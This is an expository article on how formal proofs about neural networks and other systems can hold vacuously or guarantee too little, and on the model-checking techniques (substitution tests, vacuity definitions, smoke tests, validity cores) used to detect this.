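# Vacuous and trivially satisfied guarantees in the formal verification of learning systems

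## What a verified property says, and how it can say too little

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually found by a computer, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers routinely apply it to integrated circuits, and they also use it to find bugs and security holes in software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a person. Verification is attractive because a proof, unlike a test of one input, can cover every input in a region, including those nobody thought to try.

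A proof establishes one exact statement, which can be true and still carry very little information. A car maker might prove that its car always brakes after its detector reports a pedestrian. The proof would also hold for a car whose detector never reports anyone.

### Models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure for formal verification. An engineer supplies a model of the system (a mathematical description of what it does), a model of the environment in which it operates, and a property that the system should have in that environment. The property, written precisely enough for a machine to check, is called the specification. A program called a verifier then checks whether the modeled system has the property in the modeled environment. If it doesn't, the verifier typically returns a counterexample,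 which is a particular run that breaks the property. If it does, some verifiers also return a proof.

For neural networks the specification usually takes one form, which Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) set out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. A precondition P picks out a set of inputs and a postcondition Q picks out the acceptable outputs. The network N has the property if:

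*for every input x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))*

Verifiers look for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If they find one, the property is false. If they can show that no such input exists, the property counts as verified. Brix and colleagues point out that an attack that finds no violation does not imply that the property holds. The verifier has to rule out violations across the whole input region, and the most successful tools do so by calculating bounds on the network's output, then splitting the problem into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose.

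*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output, and it multiplies positive inputs by 34. Let P be "x lies between 20 and 21" and Q be "the output is at most 800". The largest output under P is 34 × 21 = 714, so no input that satisfies P violates Q, and the verifier reports success.

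Suppose someone mistypes P as "x is at least 21 and at most 20". No number meets that condition, so no input can satisfy P and violate Q. The verifier again reports success, as it would for any network. The same happens if P is unchanged and Q becomes "the output is either at most 800 or above 800". *VerusEval* (2026), a paper on specifications that language models write for programs, gives the general rule that every program satisfies the specification if P is always false or Q is always true. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell these cases from the informative one.

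### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or else "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. Its developers first stored the decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics. They then trained 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives each of the five advisories a score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

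*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. The precondition of Property 3, a typical example, is that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with both speeds above 960 feet per second. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The team proved this property for all 42 networks they tried.

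The verifier ran out of time on property 7, and on property 8 it found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The team later judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so it was the specification that needed correcting.

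### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the object it analysed. It is complete if it can also settle every question correctly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires that a complete verifier never answer "unknown" and report only real violations. An incomplete verifier can still be trusted when it reports a property as proved, provided it is sound.

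Both kinds took part in the 2026 edition of the annual competition for these tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, calculates bounds once or twice and answers "unknown" if they are not enough to decide the property. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winning tool. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since a worse output may lie between the samples.

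A sound procedure can also have an unsound implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but their implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. They measured the accumulated error and corrected for it when it grew, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked at least one result as incorrect for eight of the thirteen tools, though that count also includes violations reported without a valid counterexample.

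An unsound verifier can produce a false proof. Everything that follows concerns proofs that are correct.

### A braking car and five ways to prove too little

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents an emergency braking system for cars, with a camera, a learned pedestrian detector and a controller that applies the brakes. The detector counts something as a pedestrian when its confidence passes a threshold of 0.448. Suppose the specification for such a system is that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes soon after. If the threshold were raised above any confidence the network can reach, the detector would never report a pedestrian, and the car would satisfy the specification on every journey without ever braking for anyone.

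Here the condition never occurs, which logicians call antecedent failure. This can be dangerous even when the condition fails only some of the time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception software could not consistently classify her as one type of object. If "reports a pedestrian" means that the software has consistently classified the object as a pedestrian, a car can hit someone in this way without breaking the rule.

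A specification can also fail because its requirement is too weak. Without the word "soon", the rule becomes "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the car eventually brakes". Any car that keeps stopping at traffic lights satisfies that, even without a detector. Restoring "soon" helps, but "brakes" is still vague. The emergency-braking system in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking, and light braking would satisfy the rule even if the car still hit the pedestrian. This version of the rule is not empty, since a car can violate it, but it is much weaker than anyone wants.

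The ACAS Xu benchmark shows that a list of properties can look thorough and still guarantee little. It has 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Suppose the networks were replaced with 45 dummies that ignore their inputs, each always giving the same advice and giving "clear of conflict" a low score that is neither the best nor the worst. The dummies would pass all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, because properties 1 and 2 require only that this score stay under a limit and not be the worst, and properties 3 and 4 require only that it not be the best. They would pass four more if each dummy's fixed advice suited the property that applies to it. They would fail only properties 6 and 10, which require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. The real networks fail more instances than that, given their results on property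 2. The benchmark exists to compare verifiers, and nobody proposes to certify an aircraft on it, but a reader who saw only "184 of 186 properties verified" would be badly misled.

Whether a property is empty depends on the system as well as on the wording. A dummy system that always advises a turn would satisfy property 3 whatever the precondition was. The precondition makes a difference for the real network that handles two aircraft at the same altitude after a "clear of conflict" advisory. Katz and colleagues also proved property 6 for that network, so it advises "clear of conflict" in other situations.

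A third problem is that the proved region can miss the inputs that matter. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the inputs a network receives in operation usually fill only a small part of its input space, and that in most cases nobody can define that part mathematically. The common substitute is a small region around each training example. For the car, this means proving that the network still detects the pedestrian in a stored photograph after slight changes to the pixels (a robustness certificate). The proof doesn't show whether it would detect a different pedestrian at dusk. Some of the regions are very small. For a 2026 competition benchmark involving an indoor robot's camera, the proposers give the example of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

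Property 3 of ACAS Xu has the same weakness, though less obviously. Two aircraft flying at each other at those speeds close at least 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. For encounters at the same altitude, the proof therefore covers only those in which it is too late for a turn to prevent a collision.

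Sometimes the proof is about a different network from the one in use. The car maker may verify the detector as trained and then compress it to fit the chip in the car. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that, even without compression, verifiers typically analyse a copy of the network in a standard exchange format, and often treat its arithmetic as exact when the deployed program rounds. For a competition benchmark on database indexing, the proposers found the original tree of small networks awkward to verify, so they deliberately replaced it with a single larger network trained for the purpose. A proof about the larger network does not carry over to the tree.

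The remaining possibility is that the model of the environment is wrong. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) considers the requirement that a car never hit a pedestrian. Its formal model assumes limits on how fast pedestrians move and on how far the sensor can misjudge the position of a pedestrian within sensor range. The proof no longer applies if a pedestrian runs faster than the model allows, or if a dirty lens pushes the sensor's error past the assumed limit.

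A property is vacuous in the logician's sense when some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the verdict. Only a condition that never occurs and a requirement that nothing could fail are vacuous in this sense. When the region, object or environment is mismatched, the proof is still informative, but about the wrong thing. A tool can check for vacuity using only the specification and the model, but someone has to measure real pedestrians to discover, for example, that they run faster than the model allows.

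The obvious repair to the braking rule is to drop the detector from it and require that the car not collide with anyone. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system in this way, because it is hard to say formally what a correct recogniser of humans would be. A detector that never reports a pedestrian then no longer helps the car satisfy the rule, because a car that fails to brake will hit someone in the model. But the proof now needs models of how pedestrians move and how often the detector misses them, and its value depends on how good those models are.

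### Vacuous bounds in learning theory

Machine-learning theorists use "vacuous" differently, for a generalization bound (a guarantee about how often a trained model will err on new data) that every classifier satisfies. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), most generalization bounds add the error rate on the training data to a measure of the model's complexity divided by a function of the number of training examples, typically its square root. With a training error of 0.02, a complexity of 128 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 + 128/100 = 1.3, or 130 per cent. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so every classifier satisfies this bound.

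The statement resembles a postcondition that nothing can fail, but it is vacuous because the derivation was too loose, not because the property was too weak. A tighter derivation, or more data, can bring the bound below 1 without any change to the model. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) obtained bounds below 1 for networks with millions of parameters and far fewer training examples. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) shows the effect of data on a bound for the language model GPT-2 Small. Random guessing scores 15.62 bits on its measure of error. With a calibration size of 32,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and so vacuous; with 200,000, it fell to 14.84 bits.

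### Assumptions are not a defect

Every proof about a physical system rests on assumptions, which are better stated than hidden. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives this as the reason for writing down a model of the environment. Seshia and colleagues also suggest that a system should monitor its assumptions while it runs, to detect when the guarantee no longer applies. It is useful to ask whether an assumption holds where the system will operate and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

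Strong assumptions can even help when the aim is to find failures. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice second by second avoid each other, which properties of a single decision cannot settle. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A proof of safety under those assumptions would not have covered imperfect sensors, delayed or ignored advisories, or intruders that turn or change speed. But they found collisions, even though an intruder that flies straight is among the easiest a real system will meet.

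## How model checkers detect vacuous properties

In the 1990s, engineers verifying computer hardware kept finding properties that held only because the situation of interest never arose, as with the braking car whose detector never reports a pedestrian. They developed an automatic test that alters part of a property and checks whether the result changes. According to *Timed Vacuity*, most industrial model-checking tools now include some form of vacuity detection.

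### Model checking and temporal logic

A model checker is a verifier for systems that move step by step between states, usually finitely many. The engineer lists the states, marks the one where the system starts, specifies which states can follow which, and records the basic facts true in each. A run is an endless sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows the permitted steps. The checker explores all the states and either establishes that a property holds on every run or returns a run that breaks it. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), point out that this saves the engineer from inventing test cases, but the check is only as thorough as the properties the engineer supplies.

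Engineers write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". G f ("always f") means that f is true now and at every later moment. F f ("eventually f") means that f is true now or at some later moment. If "pedestrian" stands for "the detector reports a pedestrian", the braking rule without the word "soon" becomes:

*G(pedestrian → F brake)*

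The arrow means "if ... then". Such a statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.

### From antecedent failure to vacuity

In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) trace the idea to Beatty and Bryant, who described antecedent failure in 1994. The antecedent is the "if" part of a property. Antecedent failure occurs in G(p → q) when the system cannot reach any state where p is true, so q has no effect on the result.

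Many properties are more complicated than a single "if ... then". In 1997 Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, generalised the idea of vacuity to any part of a property that does not affect the result. They also reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20 per cent figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory and covers only first runs, so it does not show how many vacuous properties remain when a design is finished.

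The definition needs some notation. Let φ be the property, ψ a part of it (a subformula) and M the model. Write φ[ψ ← ψ′] for the property that results from replacing ψ with some other formula ψ′. Then:

*ψ does not affect φ in M if, for every formula ψ′, M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] exactly when M satisfies φ*

A property holds vacuously in M if it holds and at least one of its parts does not affect it.

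### Polarity and the substitution test

Taken literally, the definition requires infinitely many checks, one for each replacement. For a part that occurs only once, a single check is usually enough, because one replacement is harder to satisfy than all the others.

The replacement depends on the part's polarity. A part has positive polarity if it lies under an even number of negations (including none) and negative polarity if the number is odd. The "if" side of an implication counts as one negation, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". In the braking rule, "F brake" is therefore positive and "pedestrian" is negative.

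If a positive part becomes true in fewer states, the property can only become harder to satisfy. Replacing the part with the constant "false", which is true in no state, therefore makes the property hardest to satisfy. For a negative part the direction is reversed, so the hardest replacement is "true". The substitution test consists of replacing the part with the relevant constant and running the model checker again. If the altered property still holds, it would hold with any replacement, so the part does not affect the result. If the altered property fails, the part matters.

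Beer and colleagues limited the computation by testing only one part of each property. They used a restricted class of formulas, in which at most one side of each "and", "or" or "if ... then" counts as interesting, and replaced only the smallest interesting part. This takes one extra check, on a formula no more complex than the original. Kupferman and Vardi (1999; journal version 2003) extended the test to every part of a formula and to CTL\*, a much richer logic. Trying every replacement separately can require work that grows with the square of the formula's length.

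Purandare and Somenzi made the thorough check practical. They replaced only the basic facts, such as "pedestrian" and "brake", because if none of those replacements passes, no replacement of a larger part will pass either. Their program also evaluates the original formula and all its altered versions together. The states that satisfy an altered version bound the states that satisfy the original, or the reverse, so work on one shortens work on the other. The worst case is still quadratic, but on most of their designs the thorough check took about as long as ordinary model checking, and occasionally it was faster.

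### The test on a small braking model

For example, a car might have two states. In *cruise* it drives normally, and it can stay there or move to *brake*, where it slows for a traffic light before returning to *cruise*. Its pedestrian detector's threshold is too high for it to report anyone, so "pedestrian" is false in both states.

The model checker confirms that G(pedestrian → F brake) holds. To test "F brake", which is positive, the tool replaces it with "false":

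*G(pedestrian → false)*

The altered property means that the detector never reports a pedestrian. This is true in the model, so the altered property passes. "F brake" therefore does not affect whether the original rule holds, and the rule would still pass if an engineer had written "eventually accelerates" instead.

To test "pedestrian", which has negative polarity, the tool replaces it with "true". The result simplifies to G F brake, which means the car brakes again and again forever. This property fails because the car can stay in *cruise*, so by the definition "pedestrian" does affect the rule, even though it is never true. The tool reports that "F brake" has no influence, and the engineer has to work out that the cause is the detector, which never signals a pedestrian.

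Suppose the engineer corrects the threshold. The model gains a third state, *alert*, in which the detector reports a pedestrian and the car is not yet braking. The car can move from *cruise* to *alert*, and from *alert* it always moves to *brake*. The original rule still holds, but G(pedestrian → false) now fails, and the checker returns a run that breaks it. One such run is:

*cruise, alert, brake, then cruise for ever*

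This run is a witness that the rule holds non-vacuously. The detector reports a pedestrian and the car then brakes, so "F brake" affects whether the run satisfies the rule. The run also violates G F brake, because the car eventually stops braking for good, so "pedestrian" matters too. A run that repeated *cruise, alert, brake* forever would satisfy G F brake, so it would show only that "F brake" matters.

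The test can also expose a weak requirement when the condition does occur. If the road has enough traffic lights that the car cannot stay in *cruise* forever, G F brake holds. The tool then reports that "pedestrian" has no influence, because the rule sets no deadline and braking at lights is enough to satisfy it. The engineer can then add a deadline. *Timed Vacuity* extends vacuity detection to properties with explicit time limits, where the limit itself may make no difference.

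The vacuity test requires only one witness, however. If the detector reports one pedestrian in a thousand, *alert* is still reachable and the rule passes. The test also covers only the model, in which engineers often treat a sensor as an input that may take any value at any time. This makes *alert* reachable whatever the real network does, so the test would miss a threshold that stops the deployed detector from ever reporting a pedestrian. Vacuity can also have other causes in the model. Contradictory assumptions can leave it with no runs at all, so that every altered property passes, and a learned policy may keep the condition from arising by avoiding pedestrians.

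A set of rules can force a vacuous result before anyone has built a system. Suppose a car maker tightens the braking rule so that the car must be braking whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. To prevent needless braking on motorways, the maker also adds an overly broad rule that the car never brakes there. Any car that satisfies both rules must have a detector that never reports a pedestrian on a motorway. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and the conflict appears only when someone checks them together.

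### What a thorough check found

Purandare and Somenzi ran their program on 588 formulas from 88 models, and 470 of the formulas passed. The program generated 2,880 altered versions, of which 547 also passed. Those 547 came from 100 formulas in 35 models, so about one in five of the formulas that passed did so vacuously.

For comparison, they ran the method of Beer and colleagues on the 411 formulas it could process and found vacuous passes in 34. Part of the gap comes from the 177 formulas that the older method could not process. The rest comes from its drastic replacements, as a floating-point multiplier in the collection illustrates.

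The multiplier takes three clock cycles to produce a result, so most of its properties have the form "if p holds now, then q holds three cycles later". The older method replaces q with "false", so the altered property requires that p never hold. Because p holds in the first cycle, the altered property fails and the method reports no vacuity.

The thorough check altered the basic facts one at a time. One property required the output to be valid whenever an operation started with two valid inputs. "Valid" here excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit does not support. Of 24 altered versions, 20 passed. Purandare and Somenzi examined them and found that the environment model never set one of the multiplier's inputs, and that an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was always valid, so the property did not need its condition.

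The check found no error in another design, a circuit that averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. But it showed that the circuit satisfied a stronger property, which the engineers could add to their list.

Purandare and Somenzi contrast this approach with coverage measurement, which alters the model instead of the property and counts how many alterations make some property fail. Replacing the ACAS Xu networks with dummies that ignore their inputs is a crude form of coverage measurement. Coverage measurement finds behaviour that the properties leave unconstrained, whereas vacuity detection finds parts of a property that add no constraint.

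They also suggest altering a property's operators. For example, a tool could replace "the car can brake" with "the car must brake" and check whether the stronger property still holds. If "the car must brake" fails, the tool could try the weaker version. If that fails too, the model is further from what the engineer expected than if only the stronger property had failed.

### Properties that mention the same thing twice

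The substitution test relies on there being one replacement that is hardest to satisfy. That can fail when a part occurs more than once. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) gives a common example, a property of the form G(ψ → θ) ∧ F ψ, where ∧ means "and". An engineer who wants to avoid antecedent failure might write the braking rule in this way:

*G(pedestrian → F brake) ∧ F pedestrian*

Here "pedestrian" is negative in the first half and positive in the second. Replacing both occurrences with "true" makes the first half harder to satisfy and the second half trivial, and replacing both with "false" does the opposite. Even a single occurrence can cause this problem if it is an operand of an operator such as "if and only if", because making the operand easier to satisfy can make the whole formula either easier or harder to satisfy. *Regular Vacuity* notes that industrial specification languages contain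 such operators.

One response is to test each occurrence separately, as Purandare and Somenzi do, but this can miss an empty property. For example, every car satisfies G(brake ∨ ¬brake), where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", because a car is always either braking or not braking. Replacing the first "brake" with "false" leaves G ¬brake, which fails for the repaired car because it sometimes brakes. Replacing the second with "true" leaves G brake, which also fails because the car doesn't always brake. Under this method, both occurrences therefore count as relevant, although the property excludes nothing.

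Replacing both occurrences at once solves this case, since the property holds whatever "brake" becomes. But if the tool tries only the constants "true" and "false", it can report vacuity in a property that has real content. Gurfinkel and Chechik give an example that needs two more operators. X f means that f is true at the next moment, and A means "whichever way the system goes from here". With "brake" as the basic fact, their formula is:

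*AG(AX brake ∨ AX ¬brake)*

This requires every reachable state to determine whether the car will be braking at the next moment. A car that can either brake or not brake from the same state violates it. But if both occurrences of "brake" are replaced with "true", or both with "false", the formula holds in every model, because a constant has the same value in every state. The constants-only test would therefore classify the property as vacuous in every model where it holds.

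### Rival definitions

All the definitions that Gurfinkel and Chechik compare agree with Beer and colleagues' original definition when a part of a formula occurs only once. The basic braking rule is therefore vacuous under all of them for the car with the silent detector. The definitions differ when a part occurs more than once, as in the formula about settled braking.

The formula holds in a model of a parked car with a single state, where the brake is on and the only transition leads back to that state. Gurfinkel and Chechik argue that the formula should not count as vacuous in "brake" in any model, because it depends directly on the value of "brake" in each possible next state.

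The test for syntactic vacuity, which extends the definition of Beer and colleagues to repeated parts, replaces all occurrences of "brake" with each formula the logic can express in turn. In a one-state model, each formula is either always true or always false, so every replacement passes and the property counts as vacuous. Adding a windscreen wiper that can switch on or off at any moment changes the verdict to "not vacuous", even though the wiper has nothing to do with the brake. The wiper adds a new fact to substitute for "brake", and that replacement fails because whether the wiper will be on at the next moment is not settled.

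A vacuity verdict can also depend on the logic used to write the replacements, even when the system and the property stay the same. For example, a car might brake at the first moment and never again, and the property might be "if it brakes at the second moment, it brakes at the third". Nothing changes from the second moment on, so any formula about the present and future has the same value at the second and third moments. Replacing "it brakes" with any such formula therefore leaves the property true. If the logic gains an operator for "at the previous moment", the replacement can also be "it was braking at the previous moment". That formula is true at the second moment and false at the third, so this replacement makes the property false.

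Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity in 2003 to avoid such results. They replace the part with a new variable x, which can follow any pattern of true and false values over a run, even one that no formula describes. A property is vacuous if it still holds for every pattern of x. In the example with three moments, x can be true at the second and false at the third, so the property is not vacuous in either language. A property in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run and must hold on every run. Detecting trace vacuity for LTL is in the same complexity class as model checking.

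The formula about settled braking compares different ways the system could continue, so it lies outside LTL. The closest equivalent of the trace-based test assigns x a value at each state in the tree of all possible continuations. The parked car's tree has only one branch, so the value of x in the next state is always settled and the property still counts as vacuous. If the engineer instead describes the parked car with two identical states, each of which can lead to either, no temporal formula can distinguish this model from the original. But the tree now branches, so x can be true in one copy and false in the other, and the property is no longer vacuous.

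Gurfinkel and Chechik's robust definition, which they call bisimulation vacuity, removes this dependence. A property is vacuous only if it holds for every assignment of x in the given model and in every model with equivalent behaviour. The two-state version is one of those models, so the property is not vacuous, no matter how the engineer describes the parked car. A formula that is true in every model, such as G(brake ∨ ¬brake), is still vacuous under this definition.

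| Is the settled-braking formula vacuous in "brake"? | One parked state | With a wiper added | With two identical parked states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with "true" and "false" only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syntactic: replace with any formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trace-based, applied to the tree of continuations | Yes | No | No |
| Robust | No | No | No |

Detecting this robust form of vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, a widely used branching logic, so the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. It is even harder for the richer CTL\*. But Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the problem reduces to ordinary model checking when a property holds and concerns only what happens on all continuations. Both the braking rule and the settled-braking formula are of this kind.

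No definition of vacuity is universally accepted. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) objects that all existing definitions depend on how a property is written, so rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can change whether it counts as vacuous. Purandare and Somenzi had already met a practical case of this problem in the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which philosophers around a table share the chopsticks between them. One property required that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick, and described each philosopher as holding the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. The model stored one bit for each chopstick a philosopher might hold, so the check reported that a shorter formula about two of those bits would do. The two formulas were equivalent, so using the shorter one would not have improved the verification.

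### How many of the alarms matter

Purandare and Somenzi called reports like the one about the philosophers "noise" but thought the bugs found by the thorough check justified tolerating them. They judged that most vacuous passes led to better verification, though they did not count how many of the 547 did. The total is a poor guide because one formula can produce many reports. One passing formula on a dining-philosophers design produced 40 of the 547, and five other designs accounted for 335.

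Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, cited studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. They also noted that checking some definitions of vacuity takes a lot of computation. An engineer might therefore wait a long time for results of no interest. They proposed checking only for temporal antecedent failure, which extends Beatty and Bryant's original idea to conditions that unfold over time.

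A stricter version of the braking rule shows the difference from ordinary antecedent failure:

*G(pedestrian → X(pedestrian → X brake))*

Suppose a property requires the car to be braking at the next moment whenever the detector has reported a pedestrian at two successive moments. Suppose also that the detector loses every pedestrian after one moment, a simplified version of the inconsistent classification in the Tempe accident. The detector sometimes reports a pedestrian, so a check that looks only for reachable pedestrian reports passes. But the detector never makes two reports in a row, so the property holds whether or not the car brakes.

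The substitution test would detect this too, by replacing "brake" with "false" and running the checker again. Ben-David and colleagues instead use the automaton that the checker builds for the original property, a small machine that follows a run and tracks how far the condition has progressed. In this example, the automaton would never get past the first report. Their method can also show why the property is vacuous, and in their experiments it added negligibly to the total running time.

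Temporal antecedent failure would not flag the settled-braking formula, which contains no condition that could fail to occur. It would not flag the philosophers' chopsticks either. In the experience of Ben-David and colleagues, every case it flags indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

Ben-David also co-wrote the 1997 IBM paper, which made the same claim about vacuous passes in general. The two claims can be reconciled. The 1997 method replaced one large part of each formula, so it mostly found properties with a major fault. Harmless reports became more common as later methods examined every basic fact, and the new definition focuses again on the kind of failure that the early tools were best at finding. However, both claims rest on their authors' experience, and the newer one covers fewer cases.

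The narrower check also misses some real faults. It would not have led the engineers to the multiplier's overflow, because it finds only conditions that never occur, and the condition in the multiplier's property did occur. It would also pass the car that keeps stopping at traffic lights, because that car's detector does report pedestrians and the fault is that a rule has no deadline. Since searching for temporal antecedent failure takes almost no computation, an engineer can do it for every property and save the thorough check for those where missing a weakness would be most dangerous.

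## How to find the assumptions a proof depends on

Vacuity detection alters a property to see which parts of it matter. Engineers can alter the assumptions behind a proof in the same way. They can start by checking whether any assumptions contradict each other, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. An engineer who assumes that the road is both dry and wet can prove both that the car stops in time and that it doesn't.

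### An empty input region

This mistake is easy to make when the conditions come from different places. Suppose a pedestrian detector takes the brightness of the scene, x, from 0 to 1, as one of its inputs. If one file restricts a query to daylight (x ≥ 0.8) and another excludes glare (x ≤ 0.6), no scene meets both conditions.

If the input conditions contradict each other, as in the mistyped "at least 21 and at most 20", the verifier reports success whatever the network does. It collects the constraints a counterexample would have to meet, and no input can meet both brightness conditions. Brix and colleagues call such a query unsatisfiable.

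A toy detector shows how to catch this. Its only input is x, and it has two hidden neurons and a confidence score s:

*h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), s = 0.2 + h₁ − h₂*

The score s rises from 0.2 in darkness to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and stays there for larger x. The detector reports a pedestrian when s is at least 0.448. The engineer wants to prove that it reports one whenever x is between 0.6 and 0.8. This is true because s is 0.7 throughout that range, which is above the threshold. Three checks distinguish this proof from empty ones.

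The first check is to use a solver to search for any input that meets the precondition. The solver returns an input such as x = 0.7 for the intended property, but finds none for the contradictory version, which requires x ≥ 0.8 and x ≤ 0.6.

The second check replaces the postcondition with "false", a requirement that no output can meet, and runs the verifier again. Every input that meets the precondition is now a counterexample, so the property should fail. If it still passes, the original proof covered no inputs. This check includes the network's equations, so it can find contradictions that the first one misses when a query also puts conditions on the output. For example, many inputs have a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, but this network gives none of them a score of at least 0.9, so no input meets a precondition that requires both.

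The third check applies the substitution test to the network instead of to part of a formula. The engineer deletes the network's equations and lets s take any value a confidence score can have, from 0 to 1. If the property still holds, the proof does not depend on the network. The intended property fails, as it should, because s could be 0.1. The property "s is at most 1" would still hold, even for a detector that produced scores at random.

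| Property of the toy detector | Can any input meet the condition? | Does "false" also pass? | Does it hold with the score left free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.8, then s ≥ 0.448 | Yes | No | No |
| If x ≥ 0.8 and x ≤ 0.6, then s ≥ 0.448 | No | Yes | Yes |
| If 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.8, then s ≤ 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The result of the third check depends on the range the engineer allows for s. Suppose the engineer first calculates that this network's scores always lie between 0.2 and 0.7, and lets s vary only within those limits. The property "s is at least 0.1" then holds for every allowed value of s, although the limits themselves came from the network. The condition on brightness adds nothing in this case. A property can also pass all three checks and still be easy to satisfy. For example, a detector that ignores its input and always gives a score of 0.7 also has the intended property.

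Program verifiers, which prove that ordinary code meets its specification, run the second check as a "smoke test". Boogie, a verifier from Microsoft Research, can insert the claim "false" at various points in a program and try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or no run reaches it. Unreachable code can be harmless, for example when it handles an error that cannot occur. A failure to prove "false" is weaker evidence, because the solver may have missed a contradiction or run out of time.

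### Tracing a proof to its assumptions

A smoke test can detect a contradiction among hundreds of constraints without showing which ones cause it. Many solvers can identify them by returning an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be true together. For the contradictory query about brightness, the core is x ≥ 0.8 and x ≤ 0.6. It contains neither the network nor the requirement, so the engineer can see that the proof does not depend on the detector.

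Cores are also informative when nothing is wrong. For the intended property, the solver can leave out x ≤ 0.8, because the score stays at 0.7 however bright the scene is. The engineer can therefore drop the upper limit and claim the property for glare as well, but must keep the lower limit, because at x = 0.1 the score is only 0.3.

Proofs about systems that run step by step are harder to trace because they usually work by induction. They show that a property holds at the start and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) extended the idea of a core to such proofs. The model is a list of equations, and an inductive validity core is a subset of them from which the property still follows.

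They illustrate it with a small filter. At each step, the filter applies some function *f* to a new input and its previous output to get a number *a*. It then adds the absolute value of *a* to a running total, *y*, which starts at zero. The property is that *y* is never negative. This holds for any *f* because the filter only adds absolute values, so a minimal core omits the equation for *a*. Static slicing, an older technique that keeps everything used to calculate the result, would have kept *f*. On the benchmarks, slices were on average about five times as large as the cores.

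If an equation is not in a core, an engineer could delete it, let its variable take any value, and still prove the property. This applies the third check to each part of a model. If the car maker proves that its car brakes in time and the core contains no equation for the detector, the proof would hold with any detector. Ghassabani and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every part of the property matters, so ordinary vacuity detection finds nothing. A missing equation suggests that the model is wrong or the property is weaker than the engineer thought, and the researchers had seen several examples in their own verification work.

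The simplest way to find a core is to remove each equation in turn, try to prove the property again, and put the equation back if the proof fails. This guarantees a minimal core, meaning one from which no equation can be removed without the proof failing, but it takes one proof attempt per equation. On 19 of the 476 models in the experiment, it had not finished after an hour.

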